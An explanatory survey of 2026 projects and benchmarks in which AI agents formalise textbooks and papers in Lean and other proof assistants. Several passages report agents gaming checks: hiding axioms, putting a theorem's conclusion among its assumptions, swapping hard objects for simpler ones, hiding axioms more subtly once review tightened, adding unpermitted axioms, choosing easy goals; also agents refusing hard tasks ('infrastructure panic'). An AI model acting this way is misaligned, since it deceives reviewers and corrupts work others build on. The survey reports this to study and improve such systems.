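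The agent, mostly GPT-5.2 running in Codex, read a file of rules and worked until it stopped. Whenever the terminal had not changed for 60 seconds, a script resent the same prompt telling the agent to follow the file. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. In that time the agent wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100 in subscription fees. The whole development, begun six weeks earlier, had reached 160,000 lines and more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems, but it did not yet cover the whole book.

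Urban supplied no mathematics beyond the book and the core library, but he did guide the agent. His rules file was in its 14th version, and some of its rules record past accidents, such as the agent throwing away 9,000 lines of its own work. He told the agent to replace stubs and special cases with proper definitions, and to stop looking for easy results. Twice he named a theorem and told the agent to work on nothing else until it had finished.

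One of these was the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous real-valued function from a closed subset of a suitable space to the whole space. The proof builds the extension as an infinite sum and needs facts about uniform convergence. The agent's version of those facts relied on complete metric spaces, which Munkres defines only in section 43, eight sections after stating the theorem. The agent first tried writing out the sum term by term. After almost four hours it had reached the twelfth term, and the proof had grown from 865 lines to 5,408. It then abandoned this approach, moved the missing theory ahead of section 35 and completed a proof of 10,369 lines. A textbook's order is therefore only a rough guide to the order in which definitions must appear in a library.

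Urban also printed 30 major results with assessments by ChatGPT, which he warns may be wrong, and at least two of the assessments are. Munkres proves that a product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, but the formal theorem covers only a product of two. ChatGPT's assessment nevertheless describes it as having "correct induction on finite products". The formal theorem about products of compact spaces has the same gap. The missing induction is easy on paper, but to add it to a library, someone must first define the product of any finite number of spaces.

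A later project finished the same book in a different proof assistant. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 806 results across all 39 sections, with no gaps, in 85,472 lines and 24 active days. It reports that about 83 per cent of the interaction with the agent was automated. People mostly stepped in to correct the agent's recurring faults, including a tendency to choose easy goals.

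In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents instead of one. Within a week, the agents formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions from Darij Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. The book has more than 500 pages, and the formalization took about 130,000 lines of Lean. It cost around $100,000, a thousand times what Urban paid for about the same number of lines. Part of the gap is because Urban paid by subscription. A tool he used to estimate the cost of his model calls showed running totals of over $2,500.

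In this project, "sketcher" agents chose the definitions. Each received a chunk of the book, such as a chapter, and wrote all its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. One reviewing agent compared the definitions and statements with the book, and another judged the code, including the API design. "Prover" agents then filled in the proofs. If a statement was wrong or a helper lemma was missing, they could report the problem on a shared issue list or fix it themselves. In one case, agents replaced a placeholder definition with the real one and reworked the proofs that relied on it.

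People chose the book, restarted the system several times after technical problems, and changed the agents' instructions late in the run. Until that change, the code kept growing and included what Gloeckle and colleagues call "rabbit hole" content. The new instructions led the agents to clean up the code. The intervention was small, but people used it to make a judgement about what to remove that the agents had not made themselves.

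### How the logic library got its definitions

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of definitions in more detail. The source is Jean Gallier's textbook on logic and automated theorem proving. The library doesn't use Mathlib, so its definitions start from Lean's own foundations. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

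Software converted the book to plain text. People then redrew its proof trees and other diagrams in text characters and marked assumptions that Gallier makes only in passing. For example, he remarks that a restriction on the formulas he is considering holds for the rest of the section. An agent that reads only the numbered definition would miss this.

An agent then built a concept graph. Its nodes are notions from the book, such as "propositional formula", and its links show when one notion is a kind of another, contains it, relies on it or is defined by it. At this stage the graph describes only the book's mathematics, not how to write it in Lean.

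The agent made that choice in a second graph, the formal signature graph, which assigns each concept a form in Lean. The most important decision was how deeply to embed each concept. In a shallow embedding, the agent uses Lean's own logic to express a property, such as a formula being true under every assignment of truth values. In a deep embedding, it defines formulas or proofs as data by listing every way to construct them. A theorem about all the proofs in a logical system needs a deep embedding because its own proof has to consider each possible construction. For example, Gallier presents the eight inference rules of his system G′ only as a diagram. The agents turned them into two data types, so the proof that every statement provable in G′ is valid could go through the rules one by one. That theorem depends on 79 Lean declarations from 11 items in the book.

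Implementation followed the order of dependence and took three rounds:

1. The agent wrote the data types on which everything else rests.
2. It added functions, examples and properties, such as validity.
3. It stated the theorems and lemmas, leaving every proof as `sorry`.

After each round, Lean compiled the code, and a script compared it with the signature graph. Another automatic check looked for defects that Lean accepts, such as vacuous theorem statements or data types with missing cases.

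Before proving a theorem, the agents tested the declarations it would use by looking for a counterexample or for an object that met a definition but shouldn't have. If they found one, they repaired the definition and reran the proofs that depended on it. They also checked that the repair had not inadvertently made a claim stronger than the author's. When an agent reported a theorem as finished, a further review compared it with the book, the signature graph and the history of changes.

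The agent's formalisation of Gallier's system for first-order logic still contained a serious mistake. One rule in the system allows a proof to pass from A(y) to "A(x) for all x". This is sound only if y is arbitrary, so the rule requires that y not appear free in the conclusion. The agent left out this condition, which comes at the very end of a long definition, and Lean accepted the rule without it. One could then start from "if P(y), then P(y)" and derive "if P(y), then P(x) for all x", which would mean, for example, that if one number is even, every number is.

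The automatic checks also missed this error. An agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that used the rule, and could not determine whether the proof was hard or the definition was faulty. A human expert traced the dependencies, found the missing condition and restored it. Feng and colleagues report that in similar cases agents built workarounds on a false definition, and people had to undo the whole chain of results.

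Agents proposed the definitions and carried out most of the checks, but human experts made the final decisions. The experts, all co-authors of the paper, spent about six person-months on the project. They tracked more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The finished formalisation has 4,076 declarations and about 85,000 lines.

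Feng and colleagues also say they proved 86 per cent of the theorems and lemmas, but elsewhere they count 81 of 145 (56 per cent) as fully machine-verified. The lower count requires proofs for everything a theorem depends on, which may explain the difference.

The library then became a test for models working without experts. Given the book's text, the earlier Lean code and the names of the declarations to write, the best models matched the reference version for 20.3 per cent of single items. On whole subsections, where a model has to write several related items together, every model scored below 10 per cent. The grader can reject a correct version that differs too much from the reference, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. Still, the lower scores on subsections suggest that keeping definitions consistent with each other adds to the difficulty.

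### Libraries built from many sources

In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AutoformBot on 26 open-access textbooks and lecture courses, spending about a week on each. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, produced over 45,000 declarations in about 484,000 lines of code. Humans gave them at most a few messages of general advice a day, and sometimes none. AutoformBot completed 2,855 of the 4,007 target statements (71 per cent) but finished none of the books. The team stopped work on a book when each new success began to take far more computation than the last.

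A planning agent split each book into tasks and recorded which depended on which. Worker agents wrote the definitions and proofs, reviewers compared them with the book, and a supervisor graded targets after each merge and created tasks to fix the failures. Rammal and colleagues tested these roles on one short course, giving each version of the system the same computing budget. The full system completed 77 per cent of the targets, compared with 64 per cent without ongoing planning and 51 per cent without the supervisor. Checking what had already gone into the library therefore mattered more than revising the plan.

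The workers also cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code or putting a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions. They sometimes replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold (a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up), with a much simpler one. This is the most harmful kind of cheating for a library, because every later theorem about manifolds was then about the wrong object. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but the workers responded by hiding their axioms more subtly.

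*FormaTheoria* starts from a target theorem instead of a book. The target is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the groups from which all finite groups are built. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which is spread over hundreds of papers and books. The agents find out what a theorem depends on, locate a source for each missing result and formalize that result too. In about seven months they wrote over 994,000 lines, which include proofs of the Feit–Thompson theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, a major step in the classification. Feit–Thompson states that every finite group of odd order is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from commutative groups. People had already formalized it in the proof assistant Rocq, which took six years. A formal proof of the full classification is still a long way off.

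Garg (2026) builds *EconCSLib*, a Lean library for economics and computation, by formalising individual research papers. It contains 20 fully formalised papers and four partial ones, in 986,391 lines. Fourteen of the finished papers are Nikhil Garg's own, so he could judge whether a Lean statement meant what he had intended. For each paper, agents collect the definitions and theorem statements in one short file for a person to read. The workflow also includes a review by a language model.

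| Project | Source and proof assistant | Human part | Lines | Time and cost | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Topology textbook, Megalodon | Rules file and two named priorities | 160,000 | Six weeks; about $100 for the last two | Much of the book |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Combinatorics textbook, Lean | Choice of book, restarts, changed instructions | 130,000 | One week; about $100,000 | All 340 targets |
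| Feng and colleagues | Logic textbook, Lean without Mathlib | Prepared the text, rewrote about 30% of major definitions and core results | 85,000 | Six person-months of expert work | 81 of 145 theorems and lemmas fully verified |
| Rammal and colleagues | 26 textbooks and courses, Lean | From nothing to a few messages a day | 484,000 | About a week per book | 2,855 of 4,007 targets |
| *FormaTheoria* | Papers and books on finite groups, Lean | Investigation of problems the agents could not settle | 994,000 | About seven months | Up to the Bender–Suzuki theorem |
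| Garg | Research papers, Lean | Choice of papers, review of statements | 986,000 | About a week's quota of a $200-a-month subscription per paper | 20 papers, plus 4 in part |

The completion figures measure different things. Gloeckle and colleagues counted only important theorems and definitions, which a language model selected. Rammal and colleagues counted every statement they could identify, but they accepted a theorem even if it relied on another target that still contained a `sorry`. The 71 per cent therefore includes some theorems that are not yet fully proved from Lean's axioms.

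### Shared definitions and duplicates

If two agents define the same concept separately, Lean treats the two definitions as different objects. A theorem about one doesn't apply to the other until someone proves that they are equivalent and writes the lemmas for moving between them. This is a small job for one pair of definitions, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of agents.

Gloeckle and colleagues dealt with duplication by having all the agents work in one code base. Reviewers could reject code that repeated an existing result, and other agents scanned the whole project for duplicates. Urban kept all the topology in one file and told his agent to search it before adding anything. Even so, his list of the longest proofs includes two theorems about Cauchy sequences that seem, from their names, to be the same, except that the second has "early" added. Each proof takes more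 than 500 lines. The agent may have created the second copy when moving theory forward in the book, as it did for Tietze's theorem.

The problem is harder in *FormaTheoria* because its sources already conflict. Two authors may define the same object differently, or use one name for two objects, so faithful translations of their work may not fit together. A "reconciler" agent can prove that two definitions are equivalent, write a conversion between them, or revise the newer one. It can't change the mathematical content of a definition that has already passed review. This protects earlier proofs, but it also favours whichever definition came first, even if another would have worked better for later theorems.

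Rammal and colleagues formalized each book as a separate project on top of Mathlib. Three of the books are Andrew Sutherland's courses on number theory, arithmetic geometry and elliptic curves. If two of these need a definition that Mathlib lacks, the agents have to write it twice, and nothing ensures that the two versions match. Rammal and colleagues say that people still need to put the books in order and reconcile their conventions. The agents can also duplicate definitions within a book. Experts who reviewed the code for Richard Stanley's combinatorics course found that the agents had redefined a central object, a set of partitions called L(m,n), to make one proof easier.

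In *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, an agent adds "bridge lemmas" wherever the book and Mathlib present a concept differently.

Garg's library has a shared layer for concepts that several papers use. An agent moves a definition there when it judges that other papers will need it. People check the statements of each paper but not the shared layer. In a separate project with the same name, by Bei and colleagues, a human expert in Lean writes the major definitions and statements, and a language model helps with the proofs. Garg sees the choice between these approaches as a trade-off between speed and human curation, and hopes to use the other project's definitions in his own.

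Assuming a result as an axiom avoids building the theory behind it. Rammal and colleagues allowed their agents to do this when a book states a theorem without proving it, but the agents also did it without permission. In the formalisation of Stanley's course, the reviewers found that the last two theorems, among the hardest in the book, depended on axioms the agents had added. *FormaTheoria* aims to avoid such axioms, which is one reason it has to follow its sources so far back.

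### Fields that Mathlib lacked

Rammal and colleagues' figures are the best evidence on whether agents fail where Mathlib has gaps, because the same system attempted all 26 books. It completed 314 of 325 targets (97 per cent) on four standard analysis courses (real, complex, functional and Fourier analysis). It completed 65 per cent on the four courses in geometry and topology, and 52 per cent on the three covering Lie groups, tensor categories and buildings (structures used to study groups).

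The real analysis course took about 13 lines of Lean per completed target, since Mathlib already contains most of the subject, while the course on buildings took about 1,100. The course on representations of Lie groups used roughly a quarter of the project's computation but produced less than 3 per cent of its completed targets. Workers facing this kind of task often refused to continue because they considered it too difficult, which Rammal and colleagues call "infrastructure panic".

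Absence from Mathlib does not fully explain the pattern, though. Rammal and colleagues name differential geometry and partial differential equations as two of Mathlib's large gaps, yet the agents completed 76 and 82 per cent of the targets in the courses on those subjects, both above the average. They also completed 89 per cent of a course on high-dimensional statistics, at nearly 500 lines per target, but only 41 per cent of one on Boolean functions, whose basic objects they could define in a few lines.

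A better explanation, from Rammal and colleagues, is that the hardest statements often need theory that Mathlib lacks and the book doesn't develop, so an agent has no text to translate. Gloeckle and colleagues' complete success fits this explanation. They deliberately chose a book with full proofs and few references to other works, whose content was largely absent from Mathlib but could be built directly on it.

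The four unfinished papers in Garg's library show the same obstacle in applied mathematics. Two need results from computational complexity, one needs theory about random events in time, and one needs a convergence theorem for an optimization method. For some of these papers, Garg is waiting for another Lean library to develop the complexity theory. His agents could clearly add missing theory, since they built over 76,000 lines of probability theory for the shared layer, but some gaps were beyond the project's scope.

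### Size and reuse

The five Lean projects together contain about 2.7 million lines, more than the 2.1 million that Rammal and colleagues give for Mathlib. This is strong evidence that agents can now formalise known theory in bulk, especially from a good textbook. It doesn't show that they have built a second Mathlib, because counts of lines and completed targets don't measure whether the definitions can be used for anything else.

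Garg provides one of the few measures of reuse. Fourteen of his 24 papers directly import the shared probability code and three import the auction code, so some of these definitions serve papers on quite different subjects. However, the same workflow produced both the library and the papers, and an agent can always add another lemma when a definition is awkward to use. The import counts also don't show how much of each file a paper needed.

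*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that Kontorovich, who helped lead the prime number workshop, uses "auto-canonization" for the missing step of turning autoformalized work into infrastructure that others can build on. The paper argues that autoformalization shouldn't wait for such infrastructure to be complete, since many hard papers are already within reach and working on them creates demand for the infrastructure. Rammal and colleagues plan to turn their 26 separate projects into an extension of Mathlib, and expect people to play a key role.

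A shared library also needs upkeep. The experts who reviewed the formalisation of Stanley's course found that the agents' code, written for Lean 4.28, did not compile in Lean 4.30. Someone has to update the code whenever Lean or Mathlib changes, and every duplicate definition adds to the work.

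## Controlled tests of building missing theory, model by model

Arnal and colleagues at Meta built AutoformBench to compare nine models on the same work. They built it from theorems whose proofs need theory that Mathlib lacks.

Building such theory can take longer than proving the theorem. Buzzard gave an example in a December 2025 message in the Zulip Chat Archive. The mathematician Peter Scholze had challenged the Lean community to check a technical statement about Ext groups, which Mathlib did not have at the time. The written proof took under ten lines to reduce this to a concrete statement with an eight-page proof. The community formalized the eight-page proof in six months but took over a year to formalize the reduction.

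### What people supplied and what agents had to build

Most of the 24 sources are open course notes from MIT, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that Mathlib does not directly cover but that are close enough to its contents for an agent to make progress in a single run. Mathematicians with at least PhD-level training wrote the Lean statements and the definitions behind them, and a second expert reviewed each one.

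Each agent gets these along with the textbook's proof, and has to add any other definitions and lemmas it needs. The 341 tasks contain 1,155 gaps, or "holes", each marked with `sorry`, and 230 of the tasks have just one. An agent solves a task only if it fills every hole and both the comparator and nanoda accept the result.

One task comes from a text by Francis Bach on submodular functions. Such a function F gives a number to each subset of a finite set V, and adding an element to a larger subset never raises F by more than adding it to a smaller one. Assume that F is zero on the empty set. The base polyhedron B(F) contains every list s of numbers, one for each element of V, whose total over any subset A is at most F(A) and whose total over V is exactly F(V). Write s₋(V) for the sum of the negative numbers in s. The theorem is

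min F(A) = max s₋(V) = ½F(V) − ½ min ‖s‖₁,

where A ranges over the subsets of V, s ranges over B(F), and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in s.

It is easy to show that s₋(V) never exceeds F(A), because the total of s over A is at least s₋(V) and at most F(A). Proving the first equality also requires finding an s for which the two are equal. The second equality follows from the identity |x| = x − 2 min(x, 0). Summing this over V gives ‖s‖₁ = F(V) − 2s₋(V), which rearranges to the formula above. The accepted Lean proof states the identity for ‖s‖₁ as a separate lemma.

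Bach's text omits both factors of ½. If V has one element and F is −1 on it, the minimum is −1, but the printed formula gives −2. The Lean target uses the corrected formula. An agent working from the text alone would first have had to notice that the printed theorem was false. People did this part of the work when they wrote the statements.

### Scores and the shared order of difficulty

The table gives each model's score and two other measures. The "without prompting" column counts the tasks a model would have solved if its run had ended the first time it gave up. The relative cost compares a model's cost on each task with the cheapest model's cost on that task, and gives the median over the 129 tasks that every model solved.

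| Model | Solved, of 341 | Share | Without prompting to continue | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 281 | 82% | 269 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 211 | 62% | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 201 | 59% | 184 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 181 | 53% | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 180 | 53% | 141 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 179 | 52% | 138 | 2.1 |
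| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 165 | 48% | 162 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 152 | 45% | 146 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 150 | 44% | 150 | 9.7 |

Progress between releases was fast. Astra, released in September 2026, solved 80 more tasks than Sol, released in July. Opus 5 solved 61 more than Opus 4.8, which came out about two months earlier.

Every model failed on 59 of the tasks. On the rest, largely the same tasks were hard for all of them. In any pair of models, the weaker one typically solved only two tasks that the stronger one missed. Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model solved, and missed only one that another model solved. The other eight models together solved 216 tasks, just five more than Opus 5 alone. If some models were good at algebra and others at analysis, combining their results would have helped much more.

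The gap between models is widest in some of the subjects where Rammal and colleagues' agents had struggled. On Lie groups, tensor categories and buildings, Astra solved 42 of 52 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 16. Astra's weakest subject was elliptic curves, where it solved 11 of 27 tasks.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on a model's ability to build missing theory. Two results support this conclusion. The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer models solved it (a correlation of −0.84). The average success rate also fell from 66.4 per cent on tasks with one hole to 32.5 per cent on tasks with several, and Astra's fell from 90 to 66 per cent. Some of this fall comes from the scoring rule, because one unfilled hole fails the whole task. A proof can also be long because its argument is intricate, so length is an imperfect measure of missing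 theory.

For each of Astra's accepted solutions, Arnal and colleagues kept only the code that the finished proof depends on, which removes abandoned attempts. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94 per cent of the remaining code, and proofs of the target statements made up the other 6 per cent. New definitions appeared in 73.3 per cent of the solutions, and in two thirds of those with a single hole.

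The amount of new theory per task was usually modest, though. The median solution had 300 lines, with 20 supporting lemmas and three new definitions. The most definitions in any solution was 77. The definitions in each solution also needed to work only for that one task.

### Feedback, persistence and cost

Access to Lean mattered far more than any other part of the setup. Sol solved 2.6 per cent of the single-hole tasks when it had to answer each in one reply, without tools or a chance to revise, and 70.9 per cent with the full setup. Gemini's score rose from 1.3 to 64.3 per cent.

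That test removed several things at once, so Arnal and colleagues also took away individual tools on a sample of 72 tasks. Agents could normally run fragments of Lean, compile the whole project, and search Mathlib with Loogle. Sol solved 43 or 44 tasks with every tool and 44 without Loogle, because it could still search Mathlib's files directly. When agents could neither run fragments nor compile the project, Sol solved four tasks and Gemini solved one. Models therefore reach these scores by trying code, reading the errors and trying again, and a model's ability to write correct Lean at the first attempt is a poor predictor of what it can build.

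Many agents also stopped early. When one reported failure before spending 10 per cent of its $200 budget, the harness usually sent a message saying that missing lemmas were expected and that it should keep working. After this message, Gemini went on to solve 41 tasks and DeepSeek 39. Opus 4.8 received it in 134 tasks and solved none of them. In some models, then, giving up early is a habit that a prompt can correct, much like the "infrastructure panic" that Rammal and colleagues saw. Other models stop because they correctly judge that they can't do the task.

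In 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs, the model gave up before spending its whole budget, so a larger budget would do little for most models. Astra may be an exception, because it used up the budget in 21 of its 60 failed runs.

Arnal and colleagues ran Opus 5 in two harnesses, which allows a closer look at persistence. It solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the standard harness, a difference small enough to be chance. But it solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code, and in 18 of those both runs had followed the same mathematical approach, so finding a suitable proof was apparently easier than building everything the proof needed. For Bézout's theorem, for example, which counts the points where two curves meet, Opus 5 wrote 442 lines in the standard harness and left the main algebraic part unfinished, while in Claude Code it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof at lower cost.

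Weaker models can partly make up for lower ability by working longer. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from its saved files. DeepSeek solved 101 of its 180 tasks after at least one such summary, while Astra never needed one for a task it solved. Thinking for longer also helps some models. When Arnal and colleagues lowered reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, Sol's score fell from 201 to 114, but Fable 5's did not change.

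DeepSeek is the cheapest way to get a middling score. It cost about $4,000 to run on all 341 tasks. Counting failed attempts, that is $22 per solved task, compared with $61 for Opus 4.8, which solved fewer. Astra is expensive per token, but on the shared tasks it took the fewest steps, wrote the least code, and cost less than most of the weaker models. Only Astra solved the hardest 66 of the solved tasks, so there is no cheaper option for those.

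### The effect of removing the textbook

Arnal and colleagues also removed the textbook but kept the Lean statement and definitions. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Gemini scored lower in this comparison than in the main test, where it also had the textbook and solved 179 tasks. The most likely explanation is that both models ran at lower reasoning effort. Arnal and colleagues do not give the effort setting for the textbook comparison, but when they reran both models below their main settings in a separate experiment, they got exactly the same scores, 204 for Opus 5 and 136 for Gemini. Both scores are unlikely to match by coincidence. Dropping the rule against giving up early explains the scores less well, because it would lower Gemini's score to 138 but leave Opus 5's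 at 211.

The comparison is still fair within each model because both conditions used the same settings. It suggests that these two models gain little from the book once they have a formal statement and its definitions. It does not show whether Gemini would use the book better at full effort, where it solves 43 more tasks, and it does not include Astra.

The result also doesn't mean that the agents devised the missing theory. Arnal and colleagues attribute it to the models' extensive knowledge of mathematics, and the sources are public texts on well-studied subjects. The book did help with some tasks. Opus 5 proved the Nagell–Lutz theorem, about points of finite order on elliptic curves, only when it could follow the book's sequence of lemmas. But the book hindered Opus 5 on a theorem about approximating matrices. It followed the printed argument and lost a condition on the matrix's rank,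 but found a different, working proof without the book.

### Definitions supplied by people and definitions left open

An earlier benchmark, FATE-X, also tested proofs about objects that Mathlib lacked (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025, *FATE*). It has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Thirty-eight of them use definitions missing from Mathlib, such as that of a Gorenstein ring, and these problems average 2.4 new definitions each. Lean specialists wrote the definitions, so the solver had to work out only the lemmas about them.

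Every model scored zero on FATE-X, even with 64 attempts per problem. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who wrote their proofs in ordinary language under time pressure, solved 21 per cent. The models were from 2025, among them o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and had to write each proof in full without any feedback from Lean. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' informal reasoning was correct much more often than their Lean code, and that the most common errors were invented Mathlib names and poor command of Lean. An agent with a compiler can correct many such errors, so the zero scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

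Buzzard wanted a test of definitions themselves. In December 2025 he wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize them. Two months later, in another thread there, he objected to a formal definition of a reductive group, an object central to the Langlands programme in number theory. As he understood the definition, it was wrong in characteristic p, where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0. A mistake like this can go unnoticed as long as no one works in characteristic p.

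His Jacobian Challenge leaves the definitions to the solver. It concerns compact Riemann surfaces, closed surfaces on which complex analysis makes sense. The genus g of such a surface is its number of holes. The surface's Jacobian is a g-dimensional space whose points can be added together, and the surface sits inside this space when g is at least 1. Mathematicians construct the Jacobian from integrals of certain functions along paths on the surface.

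lean-eval's *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)*, an entry in a public Lean benchmark, consists of 24 declarations with every definition and proof left as `sorry`. The solver has to:

- define the genus, and prove that it is zero exactly when the surface is a sphere up to continuous deformation of its shape;
- define the Jacobian, and show that it is a compact complex manifold of dimension g with a compatible addition;
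- define a map from the surface to its Jacobian that sends a chosen point P to zero, and prove that it is holomorphic and, for positive genus, never sends two points to the same place;
- define how a holomorphic map between two surfaces carries points of one Jacobian to the other in each direction, and prove that going back and then forward multiplies a point by the degree of the map.

The theorems take the place of a human check of the definitions. For instance, if a solver defined every Jacobian as a single point, the map from the surface would send every point on the surface to that one point, and the third requirement would fail.

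The requirements still don't fully determine the definitions. Suppose a solver defines the genus as twice its true value and the Jacobian as two copies of the real one, and maps the surface into the first copy. All the theorems on the list remain true, although both definitions are wrong. This would save the solver no effort, since it would have to build the real Jacobian first, but it shows that even a long list of properties can allow a wrong definition.

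lean-eval records a solution on 11 June 2026 by a user called rkirov, with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and some open-source contributions. The challenge has therefore been met by a person and AI systems together. The entry does not describe how they divided the work, so it can't serve as evidence of autonomous design.

Christian Merten proposed a version for curves given by polynomial equations over any field. lean-eval's *Jacobian of a smooth proper curve (Merten challenge)* includes a stronger condition, which the entry calls "the no-cheating clamp". If a map from the curve to an abelian variety (the algebraic counterpart of the spaces above) sends P to zero, exactly one map from the Jacobian must extend it. Two copies of the Jacobian would fail, because someone could change the map on the second copy without changing it on the curve. For a curve with a suitable point P, this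 condition determines the Jacobian up to isomorphism.

Axiom Prover, a system from the company Axiom Math, has now solved 264 problems on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, including Merten's problem. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an earlier version of the leaderboard with 45. The maintainers add problems over time, so these totals don't measure progress on a fixed set. They state on lean-eval that they accept any correct solution and do not test whether the code is readable or reusable.

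A solution to Merten's problem could define the Jacobian correctly and pass every check, yet still lack what a later theorem needs. One such theorem, about rational points on curves, is among the 50 recent *Annals of Mathematics* theorems that Buzzard's team has stated in Lean (*The Annals Challenge*, Xena). Its statement uses the rank of a group of points on the Jacobian. According to lean-eval's *Uniformity in Mordell–Lang for curves*, the benchmark's version of Merten's problem left out the declarations that give these points their group structure and make the rank available. The problem for this theorem therefore contains its own, fuller copy of the Jacobian file.

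### Testing definitions by using them

Feng and colleagues used a grader to compare models' definitions with an expert's. The grader examines how each data type is built, because two types can differ even where the theorems about them are logically equivalent.

In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether later statements could use an agent's definitions. Their benchmark, ReuseBench, covers eight theories that Mathlib largely lacks but could support, including Markov chains, error-correcting codes and symmetric polynomials. It has 102 definitions and 410 later statements, arranged in up to five layers, from basic properties to research results.

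One agent writes the definitions for a theory and some helper lemmas. A second agent, which is always Sol, then states the later results in Lean, one layer at a time, without proving them. It must report whenever it has to revise a definition, write a wrapper around it, or state a result unfaithfully. Suppose the first agent defines a Markov chain only for states numbered 1 to n. The basic properties would be easy to state, but stating a later theorem about a random walk on the vertices of a graph would require numbering the vertices or generalizing the definition.

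When agents worked from the textbook's wording, only 25 to 50 per cent of their sets of definitions supported every later statement without such a workaround. The problems often appeared only in the later layers, after other work already depended on the definitions. One awkward definition can fail a whole set, so most individual definitions may have been usable. Counting whole sets is still informative for a library, because one bad foundation can force people to rewrite everything above it.

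Agents did much better when Pan and colleagues rewrote the textbook definitions to state hidden assumptions and missing edge cases. The success rate, averaged over the models, rose to as much as 77.5 per cent. However, the researchers used the later layers to decide which cases to add, so the improvement depends partly on information that someone starting a new library would not have. The result still suggests that agents often go wrong in working out what a definition should cover, rather than in writing it in Lean.

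A cheaper safeguard is to try out a definition early. Pan and colleagues had an agent state a few basic properties without proving them, then asked a model to predict whether the definitions would cause trouble later. Adding these statements improved the predictions and cost about 11 per cent as much as writing the definitions. However, every ReuseBench score depends on Sol's reports of its own workarounds, and another agent might find the same definition easier or harder to use.

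AutoformBench cannot detect these problems because every task starts in a separate workspace. If two of its 27 tasks on elliptic curves need the same missing lemma, an agent has to prove it twice, and gets no credit for a version that would serve both. Arnal and colleagues say the main thing left to test is whether agents can recognise that several results lack the same theory and build it once in a reusable form. ReuseBench tests whether agents can reuse theory but not whether they can recognise what is missing, because the definitions that each theory needs were chosen in advance and put in the first layer.

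## Expert audits of the definitions that agents write

The kernel can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. ReuseBench catches some bad definitions by having a model build on them. An expert who reads the code can find others, including definitions that are correct but that no other project would use. Such reviews are slow. Two of the most detailed, both from June 2026, share an author, Vasily Ilin of the University of Washington.

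### How a bad definition spoils a checked theorem

The kernel accepts the following Lean code.

```lean
def power (x n : Nat) : Nat := 1

theorem fermat (x y z n : Nat) (hn : 2 < n) :
    power x n + power y n ≠ power z n := by simp [power]
```

The theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the definition makes every power equal to 1, so the proof only has to show that 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The theorem also doesn't require x, y and z to be positive. With ordinary powers, the statement would be false because 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ.

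Readers of this example can see the bad definition just above the theorem. In a June 2023 joke in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jireh Loreaux hid the same trick by changing the meaning of the usual power symbol, ^. Loreaux imagined the change somewhere in 500 files of code, and the theorem itself would look normal.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisor is 1, forgetting that every number also divides itself. No number meets this definition, so "every prime is even" and "every prime is odd" have no counterexamples, and Lean will accept proofs of both.

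The comparator prevents this when people fix the statement in advance, but it doesn't check the other definitions that an agent introduces in its proof. These can cause harm later, when someone imports one and uses it to state a new theorem. The definition is then part of the statement, and there is no trusted version to compare it with.

A bad definition causes problems even when Lean works perfectly. Lean itself does sometimes have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports one outside the kernel, which Lean's developers have fixed.

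### One good definition out of 62

Ilin and Nugent stated their target, Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, using Mathlib's definitions, so their agent could not make the theorem easier to prove by redefining its terms. The agent followed the proof in Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook, and a separate AI prover, Aristotle, helped with individual lemmas. The agent finished its first version without a `sorry` on 4 April 2026, after nine active days. Ilin and Nugent paid for a $200 subscription, but the Claude usage recorded over the whole project would have cost about $13,000 at list prices.

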